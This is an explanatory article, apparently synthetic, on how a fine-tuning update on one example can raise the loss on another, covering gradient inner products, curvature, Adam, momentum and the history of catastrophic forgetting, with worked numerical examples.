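# How a Fine-Tuning Update on One Example Can Raise the Loss on Another

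## What interference between training examples is

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing neural network, usually a large language model, on a relatively small set of examples. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output from its input. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts the right answer. Because the network uses the same weights for every example, an update that improves the model on one example can raise the loss on another. This effect is called interference.

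Jin and Ren (2024) give a small example in *What Will My Model Forget?*. They asked FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, which of four items is not a type of research that could serve for evaluation. The model picked "media release", but the benchmark's answer key lists "behavior study", which is a little odd. After they fine-tuned the model on this one question, it gave the keyed answer. They then retested it on a question from its earlier training, which asked whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates. The model had correctly said yes before the fine-tuning, but now it said no.

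The wording of the two questions doesn't explain this, but the model's scores give a clue. A language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. On the paraphrase question, the score for "duplicates" was 0.07 higher than the score for "not" before the correction and 0.07 lower afterwards. On the question about research, the score had fallen by 3.78 for "duplicates" and 3.38 for "not". This did no damage there because both words already had almost no probability. About a tenth of the fall carried over to the paraphrase question, slightly more for "duplicates" than for "not", which was enough to reverse their order.

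### What happens in a training step

The log-probability of an answer is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. It is zero when the model is certain of the answer, and more negative the less likely the answer is. The loss on an example is usually the same number with its sign reversed. If we count only the words "duplicates" and "not", the loss on the paraphrase question rose modestly, from about 0.66 to about 0.73, and the answer flipped only because the two words had been nearly tied. The loss on many other examples could rise this much without changing the answer, so it is useful to track the loss as well as the number of right answers.

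The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Write θ for the weights, ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on an example x, and η for the step size, also called the learning rate. One step on a single example is then

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(x; θ),

where ∇ℓ(x; θ) is the per-example gradient. No other example appears in the formula.

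In practice training usually takes several examples at a time, a batch. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes the change from a batch as the sum of the changes that its members contribute:

Δ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N, with Δₖ = −η ∇ℓ(xₖ; θ).

Many programs average over examples instead of summing, which only rescales η. Separating the examples' contributions cleanly depends on using plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or similar optimizers, which rescale each weight's change by a running history of past gradients, so one example's contribution is harder to isolate.

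A network can answer new questions because an update on one example changes weights that other examples use, but this sharing also means the update can raise the loss on those examples. In a lookup table with a separate cell for each question, correcting one cell would leave the others unchanged. In terms of gradients, each example would have its own weights, and no weight would have a nonzero gradient for more than one example. However, the table couldn't answer any question not already in it. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traces both the ability to generalize and the interference to the network's single set of shared weights.

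Shared weights alone don't explain why a particular loss went up. Reducing the loss on two examples may require opposite changes to the same weights, so even a tiny step that helps one hurts the other. Or the same change may reduce both losses at first, but the step is so long that it overshoots the point where the other loss starts to rise. A smaller step fixes only overshooting, so anyone who sees a loss rise needs to know which problem caused it. The FLAN-T5 figures don't show which occurred, since they compare only the model before the correction with the model after it.

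### Where the harm lands

The example that suffers may sit in the same batch as the one that gains. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this destructive interference and measures it with

D = 1 − |Σ xᵢ| / Σ |xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the change in loss on example i. D is 0 when all the losses move the same way and 1 when gains and losses cancel completely. If one example improves by 0.3 and another worsens by 0.2, D is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. A training curve that plots only the average would show a small, healthy-looking fall of 0.05. The same formula applied to the entries of the per-example gradients measures how far these oppose one another, and the paper uses the pair of measures to study how much of the cancellation in losses comes from opposed gradients.

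An update can also harm performance on an example that the model learned earlier and that is no longer in any batch. The old example contributes no gradient, so nothing in the update counteracts the damage. Jin and Ren studied this case by fixing one error at a time and then checking the model on 100 examples from each of 36 tasks in its earlier training. They counted an example as forgotten if the model got it right before the fix and wrong after. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) finds that simple low-rank patterns dominate the associations between learned and forgotten examples. This means that a few profiles of which old examples are vulnerable, mixed in different proportions, reproduce much of the table of how learning each new example affects each old one.

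Interference can also change behaviour that no training example covers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained models on short invented texts, one of which associates joy with the colour vermilion. That text was one of eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water, in place of answers it had previously given with high certainty. The effect was much weaker for prompts on unrelated themes such as countries or jobs. Because the training involved dozens of exposures, this case illustrates how far harm can spread but not what one step does.

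Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, call such changes in untrained behaviour fine-tuning spillover. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned models on individual samples and measured how their outputs changed. Both simple image networks and a modern language model violated expectations such as that a new sample should affect only a few outputs, and should have less effect on those further from it in meaning. This makes harm hardest to find in untrained behaviour, because a loss can be measured only if someone has written down the answer that should have stayed the same. For example, someone training a model on a text about joy would not think to write a test about the colour of sand.

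### Overfitting and forgetting

Overfitting is a gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on fresh data of the same kind. Interference concerns the effect of a particular update on a particular example, which may itself be in the training data. The two can coincide. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, trained a small network to add numbers, one random sum at a time for 50 steps each, while tracking the average loss on 100 other sums. Early on, this average rose as the loss on the current sum fell. Ruiz-Garcia calls this overfitting, but it was also interference for any held-out sum whose loss went up. From about step 400, the loss on the other sums fell steadily.

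Forgetting over a long run is the combined effect of many updates, including helpful ones. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured how long the effect of a single exposure lasted. At step 200 of a 9,536-step pre-training run, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch with text containing a 194-token passage (a token is a word or part of one), then compared the results with runs without the passage. Fifty steps later, the exposed models' loss was 0.039 nats lower on one passage and 0.044 nats lower on another (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could detect no difference.

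The final comparison could detect a remaining gain as small as 0.025 nats for one passage, but only 0.079 nats or more for the other. Because 0.079 nats is more than either passage had gained initially, the comparison gives good evidence of fading only for the first passage. Even there, the fading doesn't show that any single one of the 9,000-odd later steps did much harm. The loss on that passage may not have risen, because the models that never saw it may have caught up.

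### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with reference answers. Each step raises the log-probability of the reference answer, token by token. The loss has no term for answers to avoid, but because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the reference answer lowers the total probability of all other answers.

In preference fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt and two responses, a chosen one that a judge preferred and a rejected one. Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities by pushing the chosen response's up and the rejected response's down, and the two responses often share many words. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

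Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs prompts whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model produces several answers, the program scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Because the model generates its own training examples, each update also changes the data for later updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.

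*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) analyses supervised and preference training in a common framework, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends to reinforcement learning. In this framework, one example's influence on another depends on how strongly the network links the two and on how the loss pushes the model's outputs. Switching from one kind of fine-tuning to another mainly changes the second factor.

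### From describing forgetting to comparing gradients

The problem is much older than language models. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. As French recounts, the network's accuracy on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five passes through the new sums, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth pass it got none right. Accuracy initially fell even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both sets.

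Another experiment copied a study of people learning word lists. People had forgotten the old list gradually, but the network again forgot it abruptly. The network learned both lists without trouble when it trained on them together. McCloskey and Cohen tried other step sizes, more hidden units and freezing some of the weights, but none of these reduced the forgetting enough. The failure of other step sizes is only weak evidence that the old and new items required opposing changes to the weights, since many small steps can change the weights as much as one large step.

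In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) had networks study items in sequence and then tested what they retained. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from unseen ones as they learned more, and sometimes they got worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with memories already in place, but none solved these problems.

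These early studies counted an answer as lost unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. A network can fail this strict test while keeping much of what it learned. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, though later work found cases where more of the learning had been lost.

Shared weights do not make such a collapse inevitable, either. Ruiz-Garcia repeated the ones-and-twos experiment with a network of only 16 weights, built around the carrying of digits in binary addition, and the loss on both sets fell throughout both phases. Every sum used the same few weights, so the updates on one set helped the other. This network can represent little except addition, which makes it very different from a language model. For language models, *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* reports that training on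 each correction to convergence before moving to the next causes interference between corrections, and that going back to repeated passes in mixed batches works substantially better. This contrast is much like the one with the word lists.

Most remedies of the 1990s tried to reduce the overlap between the activity patterns that different inputs produce in the network. French's method slightly raised the activity of the busiest units and lowered the rest, so that two inputs would share fewer units. But overlap alone doesn't determine whether training on one example helps or harms another, because two examples that use the same units may well need the same change. French's review also describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change to the weights destroys earlier learning, so the size of the step matters as well as its direction.

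At least for small steps, the gradients of two examples indicate whether an update on one will raise or lower the loss on the other. In 2017 Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared the gradients of old and new examples to correct updates that would raise the loss on the old ones. In 2020 *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* described the underlying measure as well known. This measure is the rate at which the loss on one example changes as the step size of an update on another grows from zero, and it equals minus the inner product of the two gradients. Jin and Ren object that computing it for many pairs takes a lot of computation and that the results don't form a simple pattern a person could interpret. For a single pair, it requires two gradients at the current weights and no training run.

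## Predicting harm from the angle between two gradients

Write gᵢ for the per-example gradient of example i and ℓᵢ for the loss on it. A step of size η on example i changes the weights by −η gᵢ. To estimate what this does to another example j, multiply each weight's change by the slope of ℓⱼ for that weight, and add up the results. The slopes are the entries of gⱼ, so for a small step

Δℓⱼ ≈ −η gᵢ · gⱼ,

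where the dot is the inner product. If the inner product is positive, the step on i also lowers the loss on j. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the loss on j rises.

This first-order rule leaves out a correction that shrinks with the square of the step size η. Halving the step halves the predicted change but cuts the correction to about a quarter. At a small enough step, the sign of the inner product determines whether the other example's loss rises or falls, unless the inner product is exactly zero. If the gradients conflict, the first-order effect is harmful at any step size, so reducing the step cannot turn it into a benefit.

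The inner product equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is negative when the angle is more than 90 degrees. It is also symmetric, so if a small gradient step on i raises the loss on j, a step on j with the same learning rate raises the loss on i by about the same amount.

The rule also gives the progress on i itself, which is Δℓᵢ ≈ −η‖gᵢ‖², where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, derived both formulas. Dividing one by the other gives the harm-to-progress ratio:

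Δℓⱼ / Δℓᵢ → (gᵢ · gⱼ) / ‖gᵢ‖² as η → 0.

The step size cancels out of the ratio gᵢ·gⱼ/‖gᵢ‖². Suppose a model has only two weights, with gᵢ = (2, 0) and gⱼ = (−1, 3). The inner product is −2 and ‖gᵢ‖² is 4, so the ratio is −0.5, and lowering the loss on i by 0.1 raises the loss on j by about 0.05. If the step is ten times smaller, each step raises the loss on j by about a tenth as much, but lowering the loss on i by the same 0.1 takes about ten times as many steps. If the model trains on j instead, the ratio is only −0.2, because gⱼ is longer than gᵢ.

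Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use the same ratio for a network's outputs instead of its losses. The ratio measures how far the output on one input moves when training shifts the output on another by one unit. They treat it as a measure of how similarly the network treats the two inputs.

A more general rule, which also covers Adam and other optimizers, is that any small weight change Δθ changes the loss on j by about gⱼ · Δθ. Adam's first step moves every weight by roughly η, against the sign of its gradient. If gᵢ = (10, 1) and gⱼ = (1, −5), their inner product is 5, so a small plain gradient step on i lowers the loss on j. Adam's first step on i is about (−η, −η), which raises the loss on j by about 4η. A positive inner product therefore doesn't guarantee that an Adam step on i will help j, and it is safer to use the optimizer's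 actual weight change in the calculation.

The rule predicts the effect of single training steps in language models well. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on DPO and on PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared the inner product with the exact change that one training step at an earlier checkpoint would cause in the average loss on the final model's answers to held-out prompts. Across checkpoints, the squared correlation between the two was near 1, though single pairs might follow the rule less closely than this average does. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* tested individual tokens during pre-training, in models of 14 to 472 million parameters. After an early phase of training, the correlation between the straight-line prediction and the actual change in each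 token's loss was close to 1.

### Several examples in one step

A step on a batch of N examples uses their mean gradient, ḡ. The loss on example i changes by about −η gᵢ · ḡ, so the step harms i when gᵢ · ḡ is negative. Writing out the mean gives

gᵢ · ḡ = (1/N) (‖gᵢ‖² + the sum of gᵢ · gₖ over all other examples k).

The term ‖gᵢ‖², which appears only when example i is in the batch, is never negative and so helps lower the loss on i. That loss goes up only if the inner products of gᵢ with the other examples' gradients sum to less than −‖gᵢ‖².

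The protection weakens as the model learns. If gᵢ shrinks to half its length, ‖gᵢ‖² falls to a quarter, while its inner products with the other examples' gradients only halve. The other examples can therefore easily raise the loss on an example the model has nearly learned, although each step raises it only slightly because that example's gradient is short.

The average loss over the batch changes by about −η‖ḡ‖², which is never positive, even if the loss rises on some examples in the batch.

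### Where the sign comes from

A linear softmax classifier is simple enough to show what makes two gradients conflict. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the input's features, then converts the scores into probabilities. Let r be the residual, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the target, where the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The gradient for the weight that links a feature to a class is that class's residual times the feature's value. Multiplying two such gradients entry by entry and adding up gives

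gᵢ · gⱼ = (rᵢ · rⱼ)(xᵢ · xⱼ).

Suppose there are three classes, the model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the inputs have length 1 with xᵢ · xⱼ = 0.9. If i belongs to the first class and j to the second, the residuals are (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Their inner product is −1/3, so the gradients' inner product is 0.9 × (−1/3) = −0.3. If both belong to the first class, the residuals are identical and the gradients' inner product is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A small gradient step on i therefore raises the loss on j when their targets differ and lowers it when they match.

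The squared length of each gradient is 2/3, so the harm-to-progress ratio is −0.45 when the labels differ. For a step of 0.1, the rule predicts that the loss on i falls by 0.067 and the loss on j rises by 0.030. The exact changes are 0.066 and 0.031.

Putting the two conflicting examples in one batch removes the harm. Each example gets 0.67 from its own gradient and −0.3 from the other's, so both losses fall. But if i shares a batch with three examples of the second class, all equally similar to it, the sum is 0.67 − 0.9 = −0.23 and the loss on i rises. This rise can be temporary, because as the model learns the second class, those three residuals shrink and the residual on i grows, until the term from i's own gradient outweighs the other three combined.

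Examples with different labels don't always conflict. Suppose the model gives both inputs the probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), wrongly favouring the third class. The residuals are now (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8), with an inner product of +0.46. A step on either example takes probability mostly from the third class, which also helps the other example. The examples conflict once the model splits most of its probability between the two correct classes.

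If two inputs are at right angles (xᵢ · xⱼ = 0), the inner product of their gradients is zero whatever the labels. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (Sankararaman, De and colleagues, 2019) uses the two-class version of this formula to explain why large models can avoid conflict. Random inputs with many features are nearly at right angles, so an update on one barely affects the rest.

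At the other extreme, two identical inputs with different labels conflict permanently, because the model has to give both the same output. It can at best split the probability between the two labels. This can be useful when the labels are noisy. Charpiat and colleagues trained a network to align satellite images with building maps, using badly aligned maps as the targets. Three rounds of training and realigning cut the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute the result to label errors averaging out over similar inputs.

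### The same calculation in a deep network

A deep network has no fixed features to compare, but the residual still appears in the formula. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of a step on example u on the log-probabilities that the model gives for another input o as

Δ log π(xₒ) = −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, yᵤ) + error.

The left side of the formula is a list with one entry for every possible answer, which for a language model predicting one token means every token in the vocabulary. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left.

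G is the residual on the example the model trains on. It determines which scores the step raises or lowers, and how strongly. If the model gives three answers the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is right, G is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). G shrinks towards zero as the model becomes sure of the right answer.

Each entry of K, the tangent kernel, is the inner product of two gradients, one for a score on xₒ and one for a score on xᵤ. It measures how much a gradient step on the second score changes the first. In the linear classifier, an entry is xₒ · xᵤ when the two scores are for the same class and zero otherwise. Charpiat and colleagues show that in simple networks without shared weights, each entry is a sum over units. Each unit contributes the product of its activities on the two inputs, multiplied by a factor for how it affects the two outputs. That factor can be negative, so overlap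 in activity alone doesn't determine the entry's sign.

The prediction term, A, depends only on the model's current probabilities for xₒ. It converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by those probabilities, from each score's change. If every score falls by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. In the FLAN-T5 example, both scores fell, and only the small difference in how far they fell affected the probabilities.

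*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* compares the three terms to a force analysis, in which the force originates in G, and A and K shape it before it acts on the model's prediction.

The row of A for the right answer to o is the residual on o with its sign reversed. The loss on o therefore changes by about −η G(xₒ, yₒ) · K G(xᵤ, yᵤ), which equals −η gₒ · gᵤ. So the decomposition agrees with the first-order rule on the loss, and it also shows which wrong answers gain or lose probability.

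Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of a 4. It also raises the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, because the two digits look alike and K is fairly large. The prediction hardly changes for a digit that looks very different. Steps on images of a 9 likewise raise the probability of "9" for images of a 4, so over many steps the network gives "9" more probability on those images than it gives most other wrong digits. The average predictions also show this pairing for 5 and 3, and for 8 and 5.

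A language model's answer has many tokens, and each one has its own residual. The change at one token of the observed answer is a sum of contributions from every token of the trained answer. K depends on the answers as well as the prompts, because the model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Training on one answer can therefore lower the loss at some tokens of another answer and raise it at others.

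The error in the formula is of order η²‖∇z(xᵤ)‖², where ‖∇z(xᵤ)‖ measures how much a small change in the weights can change the scores on the trained example. This estimate holds if the residual stays bounded, and its constant depends on curvature. It applies only to a single step of plain gradient descent.

To explain the effect of many updates, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of learning one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. They consider it too strong to assume that K stays constant during fine-tuning. Under their weaker assumption, K may grow or shrink as long as the examples it links most strongly remain much the same.

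Experiments tested the assumption on 200 digit images, 20 of each digit, by computing K at every epoch (one pass through the training data). The results were messy for the first 30 or so epochs. After that, the size of K still changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most affected which stayed fairly stable. For language models, K took too much computation, so the experiments tracked a lower bound on its size, which was also relatively stable in supervised and preference training. This evidence is weaker, because K can change while its lower bound stays stable. The size of K also doesn't show whether the influence helps or harms. In supervised training, the bound was large for scrambled word sequences, but the updates lowered their probability.

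### Stiffness and gradient confusion

Two groups made this calculation for image classifiers before researchers applied it to language models. Fort and colleagues called the quantity stiffness and averaged either the sign of gᵢ · gⱼ or the cosine of the angle between the gradients over many pairs. Early in training a small network to classify pictures of clothing, a step on one image helped only images of the same class. Later it helped other classes too. When the network began to overfit, average stiffness fell towards zero, even within a class. An average near zero can mean that the gradients are at right angles or that helpful and harmful pairs cancel out, so it can hide a good deal of harm.

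Stiffness also depended partly on similarity in meaning. In a network trained to sort photographs into 100 narrow classes, training on an image helped images from related classes more than images from unrelated ones, although the training labels didn't indicate which classes were related. In networks trained at higher learning rates, a step on one example helped only closer neighbours, even when Fort and colleagues compared networks with the same training loss.

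In their one language experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Stiffness within a class started high, while stiffness between classes started negative and rose towards zero. The three-class example above gives the same pattern of signs for a classifier that starts with uniform predictions on similar inputs.

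Sankararaman and colleagues considered the worst pair of gradients instead of the average pair. A set of losses has gradient confusion bound c if no two of their gradients have an inner product below −c. They proved that, under certain conditions on the losses, training with a fixed step size quickly gets close to the lowest average loss. Their upper bound on the remaining gap grows with c and does not approach zero even when the step size does.

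In experiments on small photographs, wider networks had less confusion and deeper ones had more. Combining batch normalization with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, kept confusion fairly low even in very deep networks. These measurements compared gradients averaged over batches of 128 images. Averaging hides much of the disagreement between single images, so the figures are weak evidence of how often individual examples conflict.

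*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* has since found much stronger opposition between individual tokens in language models. Early in pre-training, the share of loss changes that cancelled out rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. This alone reduced the improvement in average loss per step tenfold, whereas smaller individual changes reduced it only 1.5-fold. Overshooting is an unlikely cause, because the losses became less curved along the update direction over the same period. Larger models had less cancellation. Their token gradients opposed each other more at the average weight, but there were more weights on which the gradients agreed.

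Opposite gradient signs at individual weights are thus a poor guide to harm, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also shows in fine-tuning. It compared the gradients that different prompt wordings for the same task produce in Llama3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The gradients had opposite signs at many weights, but the average cosine between two wordings' gradients was 0.543 and the lowest was 0.294. Because every cosine was positive, a small step of plain gradient descent on any wording would lower the loss on all the others. The gradients agreed least in the first layers.

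For unrelated material, the cosine can be almost zero. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) measured it between computer code and biomedical text, on the small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusted, and found −0.002 ± 0.003. By the first-order rule, a small step on one should leave the average loss on the other almost unchanged. The measurement was meant to help explain why training on both made the model worse at code than training on code alone. A near-zero cosine doesn't rule out that harm, because the rule applies to one small step and the harm was measured after a whole training run.

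Some published cosines don't measure conflict in the sense used here. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared gradients from two fine-tuning datasets that contain the same answers, and concluded that training on them might pull the model in opposing directions. It subtracted the mean gradient before computing the cosines, and used only the weights of one part of the final attention layer. Subtracting the mean can reverse a cosine's sign. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an inner product of 8, so a small step on either example lowers the loss on the other. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

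## How the step size decides whether harm appears

The first-order rule treats the loss on the other example as a straight line. Real losses bend, so a step that starts by lowering a loss can carry on past the lowest point and up the other side. The next term of the expansion accounts for this. Write Hⱼ for the Hessian of the loss on example j. This is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and it gives the rate at which the gradient gⱼ changes as the weights move. After a step of size η on example i,

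Δℓⱼ ≈ −η gᵢ · gⱼ + ½η² gᵢᵀHⱼgᵢ.

The number gᵢᵀHⱼgᵢ measures the curvature of the loss on j along the gradient of i. The loss curves upwards along the step if this number is positive and downwards if it is negative. The new term grows with the square of η, so it hardly matters for a short step but can outweigh the first term for a long one.

The two terms correspond to first-order harm, which comes from conflicting gradients, and overshoot harm, which comes from too long a step. Overshoot can raise the loss on an example even if its gradient agrees with the training example's gradient.

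### One step and three examples

A model with two weights, θ, shows both kinds of harm. It predicts x · θ for an input x, and its loss is ½(x · θ − y)², where y is the target. Both weights start at zero. Example A has input (1, 0) and target 1, B has input (1, 1) and target −1, and C has input (2, 1) and target 1.

Each gradient is the prediction error times the input, which gives (−1, 0) for A, (1, 1) for B and (−2, −1) for C. A therefore conflicts with B, with an inner product of −1, and agrees with C, with an inner product of 2. The angle between the gradients of A and C is only about 27 degrees. A step on A alone moves the weights to (η, 0), with these results:

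| Step size η | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 3.125 | 2 |

The loss on B rises at every step size. The loss on C falls until η = 0.5, where the model predicts C exactly, then rises and exceeds its starting value once η is above 1. C's first input feature is twice as large as A's, so the same step moves C's prediction twice as far as A's. The curvature term gᵢᵀHⱼgᵢ is 4 for C and 1 for B. The expansion is exact for this model, so the loss on C changes by −2η + 2η² and the loss on B by η + ½η².

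The loss on A is 0.125 at both η = 0.5 and η = 1.5, so anyone watching only A would miss the damage to C.

Smaller steps still raise the loss on B if they are repeated until the loss on A falls to 0.125. They move the weights along the same line to the same point, (0.5, 0), where the loss on B is 1.125. Smaller steps do avoid the extra harm from overshooting. At η = 1.5, the loss on B rises by 2.625, of which 1.125 comes from the curvature term.

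Small steps on A lower the loss on C only until the weights reach (0.5, 0). Beyond that point, the model's prediction for C is too high, so C's gradient reverses and conflicts with A's. Further small steps on A raise the loss on C until the model fits A exactly and the loss on C is back at 0.5. A diagnosis of "conflict" or "overshoot" therefore holds only at the current weights.

### Bounds for other losses

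Most losses aren't exactly quadratic, but a limit on their curvature still bounds the error in the first-order prediction. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. If the loss on j is L-smooth, its true change differs from the first-order prediction by at most ½Lη²‖gᵢ‖².

Suppose the gradients conflict, with inner product −c. The loss on j then rises by at least ηc − ½Lη²‖gᵢ‖². This bound is positive for every η below 2c/(L‖gᵢ‖²), so harm is certain in that range. If the loss on j is also convex, as in B, it never bends downwards. It therefore lies on or above its tangent line and rises by at least ηc at every step size.

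If a small step raises the loss on an example, a longer step in the same direction can undo that harm only if the loss has negative curvature somewhere along the way. For example, a network might multiply two weights to produce its output, with a target of 1. At weights (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0.25 and the loss, half the squared error, is about 0.28. If an update from another example lowers both weights equally, the loss first rises, reaching 0.5 at (0, 0). It then falls to zero at (−1, −1), where the output is 1.

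Now suppose that the gradients agree, with inner product c. The loss on j is certain to fall for every η below the same bound, 2c/(L‖gᵢ‖²). This is a guarantee and usually a cautious one. In the quadratic model, harm begins at

η = 2c / (gᵢᵀHⱼgᵢ)

if the curvature is positive, and never begins if it is zero or negative. The best step for j is half that long. For C, L is 5, so the guarantee covers steps up to 0.8, while harm actually begins at 1. A theorem on training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, also depends on a step-size condition.

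If the inner product is zero, positive curvature makes even a tiny step harmful, but halving η cuts the harm per step to a quarter. Twice as many steps then make about the same progress on i with half the total harm. A smaller step is therefore reasonable to try for unrelated material whose gradients are nearly at right angles, such as the code and biomedical text above.

For a batch, the second-order term contains products gᵢᵀHⱼgₖ for every pair of examples i and k, so two updates that would not raise the loss on j separately can overshoot and raise it together. In the three-example model, a step of 0.6 on A lowers the loss on C, but a batch that sums two copies of A moves the weights by 1.2 and raises it. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) describes how to compute these pairwise terms with one extra backward pass, without storing any full gradient.

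How long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate depends on the stage of training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter language model. From each saved checkpoint, they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss, then evaluated the resulting weights on the real model. From the checkpoint a tenth of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the training budget. From the final checkpoint, it did so for 5.8% to 10% of the budget, depending on batch size.

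That is encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. But the test measured average validation loss on the same kind of text, and the loss on a single example may depart from the quadratic approximation sooner. The approximation also left out the part of the Hessian that can make curvature negative.

It is unclear how much negative curvature language models have. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found some throughout pre-training, but after the initial warm-up the most negative curvature of the average loss was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. Meterez and colleagues found the two about equal in size at a batch size of 64 sequences, and the negative curvature much larger at 1,024. They suspect the negative curvature comes from nearly inactive neurons, whose tiny gradients make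 Adam's rescaling extreme. Both groups measured curvature after that rescaling. A single example's loss may have stronger negative curvature than the average loss, because averaging can cancel one example's negative curvature against another's positive curvature.

### The update that the optimizer applies

With optimizers other than plain gradient descent, the change in the weights is −ηu, where u is no longer the gradient of the current example. The expansion becomes

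Δℓⱼ ≈ −η u · gⱼ + ½η² uᵀHⱼu,

and the sign of u · gⱼ determines whether a very small step helps or harms j.

In the earlier example with gᵢ = (10, 1) and gⱼ = (1, −5), Adam's first step on i raises the loss on j even though the gradients have a positive dot product. A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't change the sign of u · gⱼ. In the other direction, a first Adam step on j lowers the loss on i by about 9η.

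On later steps Adam uses u = m/(√v + ε), where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is a small constant. The division gives more influence to weights whose recent gradients have been small. If v stays fixed, the current example's contribution to the change in the loss on j depends on a weighted inner product, the sum over weights of gᵢgⱼ/(√v + ε). A few weights with small recent gradients can give this sum the opposite sign from the ordinary inner product.

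Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, tested how much this matters for estimating each training example's contribution to the validation loss. They first estimated the contributions by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.058. Part of the disagreement may come from the different paths the two optimizers take over a whole run, so the result is only weak evidence about a single step.

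In a closer comparison with the actual changes in loss under Adam, estimates that used Adam's update had a correlation above 0.99, against about 0.74 for estimates that used plain gradients. Ding and colleagues also report a figure of 0.11 for plain-gradient estimates of the true contributions. Whether the figure is 0.74 or 0.11, the plain inner product does not reliably predict which examples Adam will harm.

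The same analysis applies to momentum. In a common setting, the running average m is 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the new gradient. In the three-example model, suppose the weights are zero and m equals B's gradient, (1, 1), when the model next trains on A. The new average is (0.8, 0.9). For small η, subtracting ηm from the weights lowers the loss on B by about 1.7η and raises the loss on C by about 2.5η. It also raises the loss on A by about 0.8η, although A is the only example in the batch.

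A's gradient still takes effect, but mostly in later steps. It contributes a tenth of its value to the current step, 0.09 to the next, 0.081 to the one after that, and so on, with the shares summing to one. Whether each share helps or harms j depends on j's gradient at that step. The loss change right after a momentum step therefore reflects earlier batches more than the current one.

### One averaged step or two in a row

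A program can train on two examples together or one after the other. If it takes i first, the step changes the gradient of j from gⱼ to about gⱼ − ηHⱼgᵢ. The step on j uses this changed gradient, so the two steps together lead to

θ″ ≈ θ − η(gᵢ + gⱼ) + η²Hⱼgᵢ.

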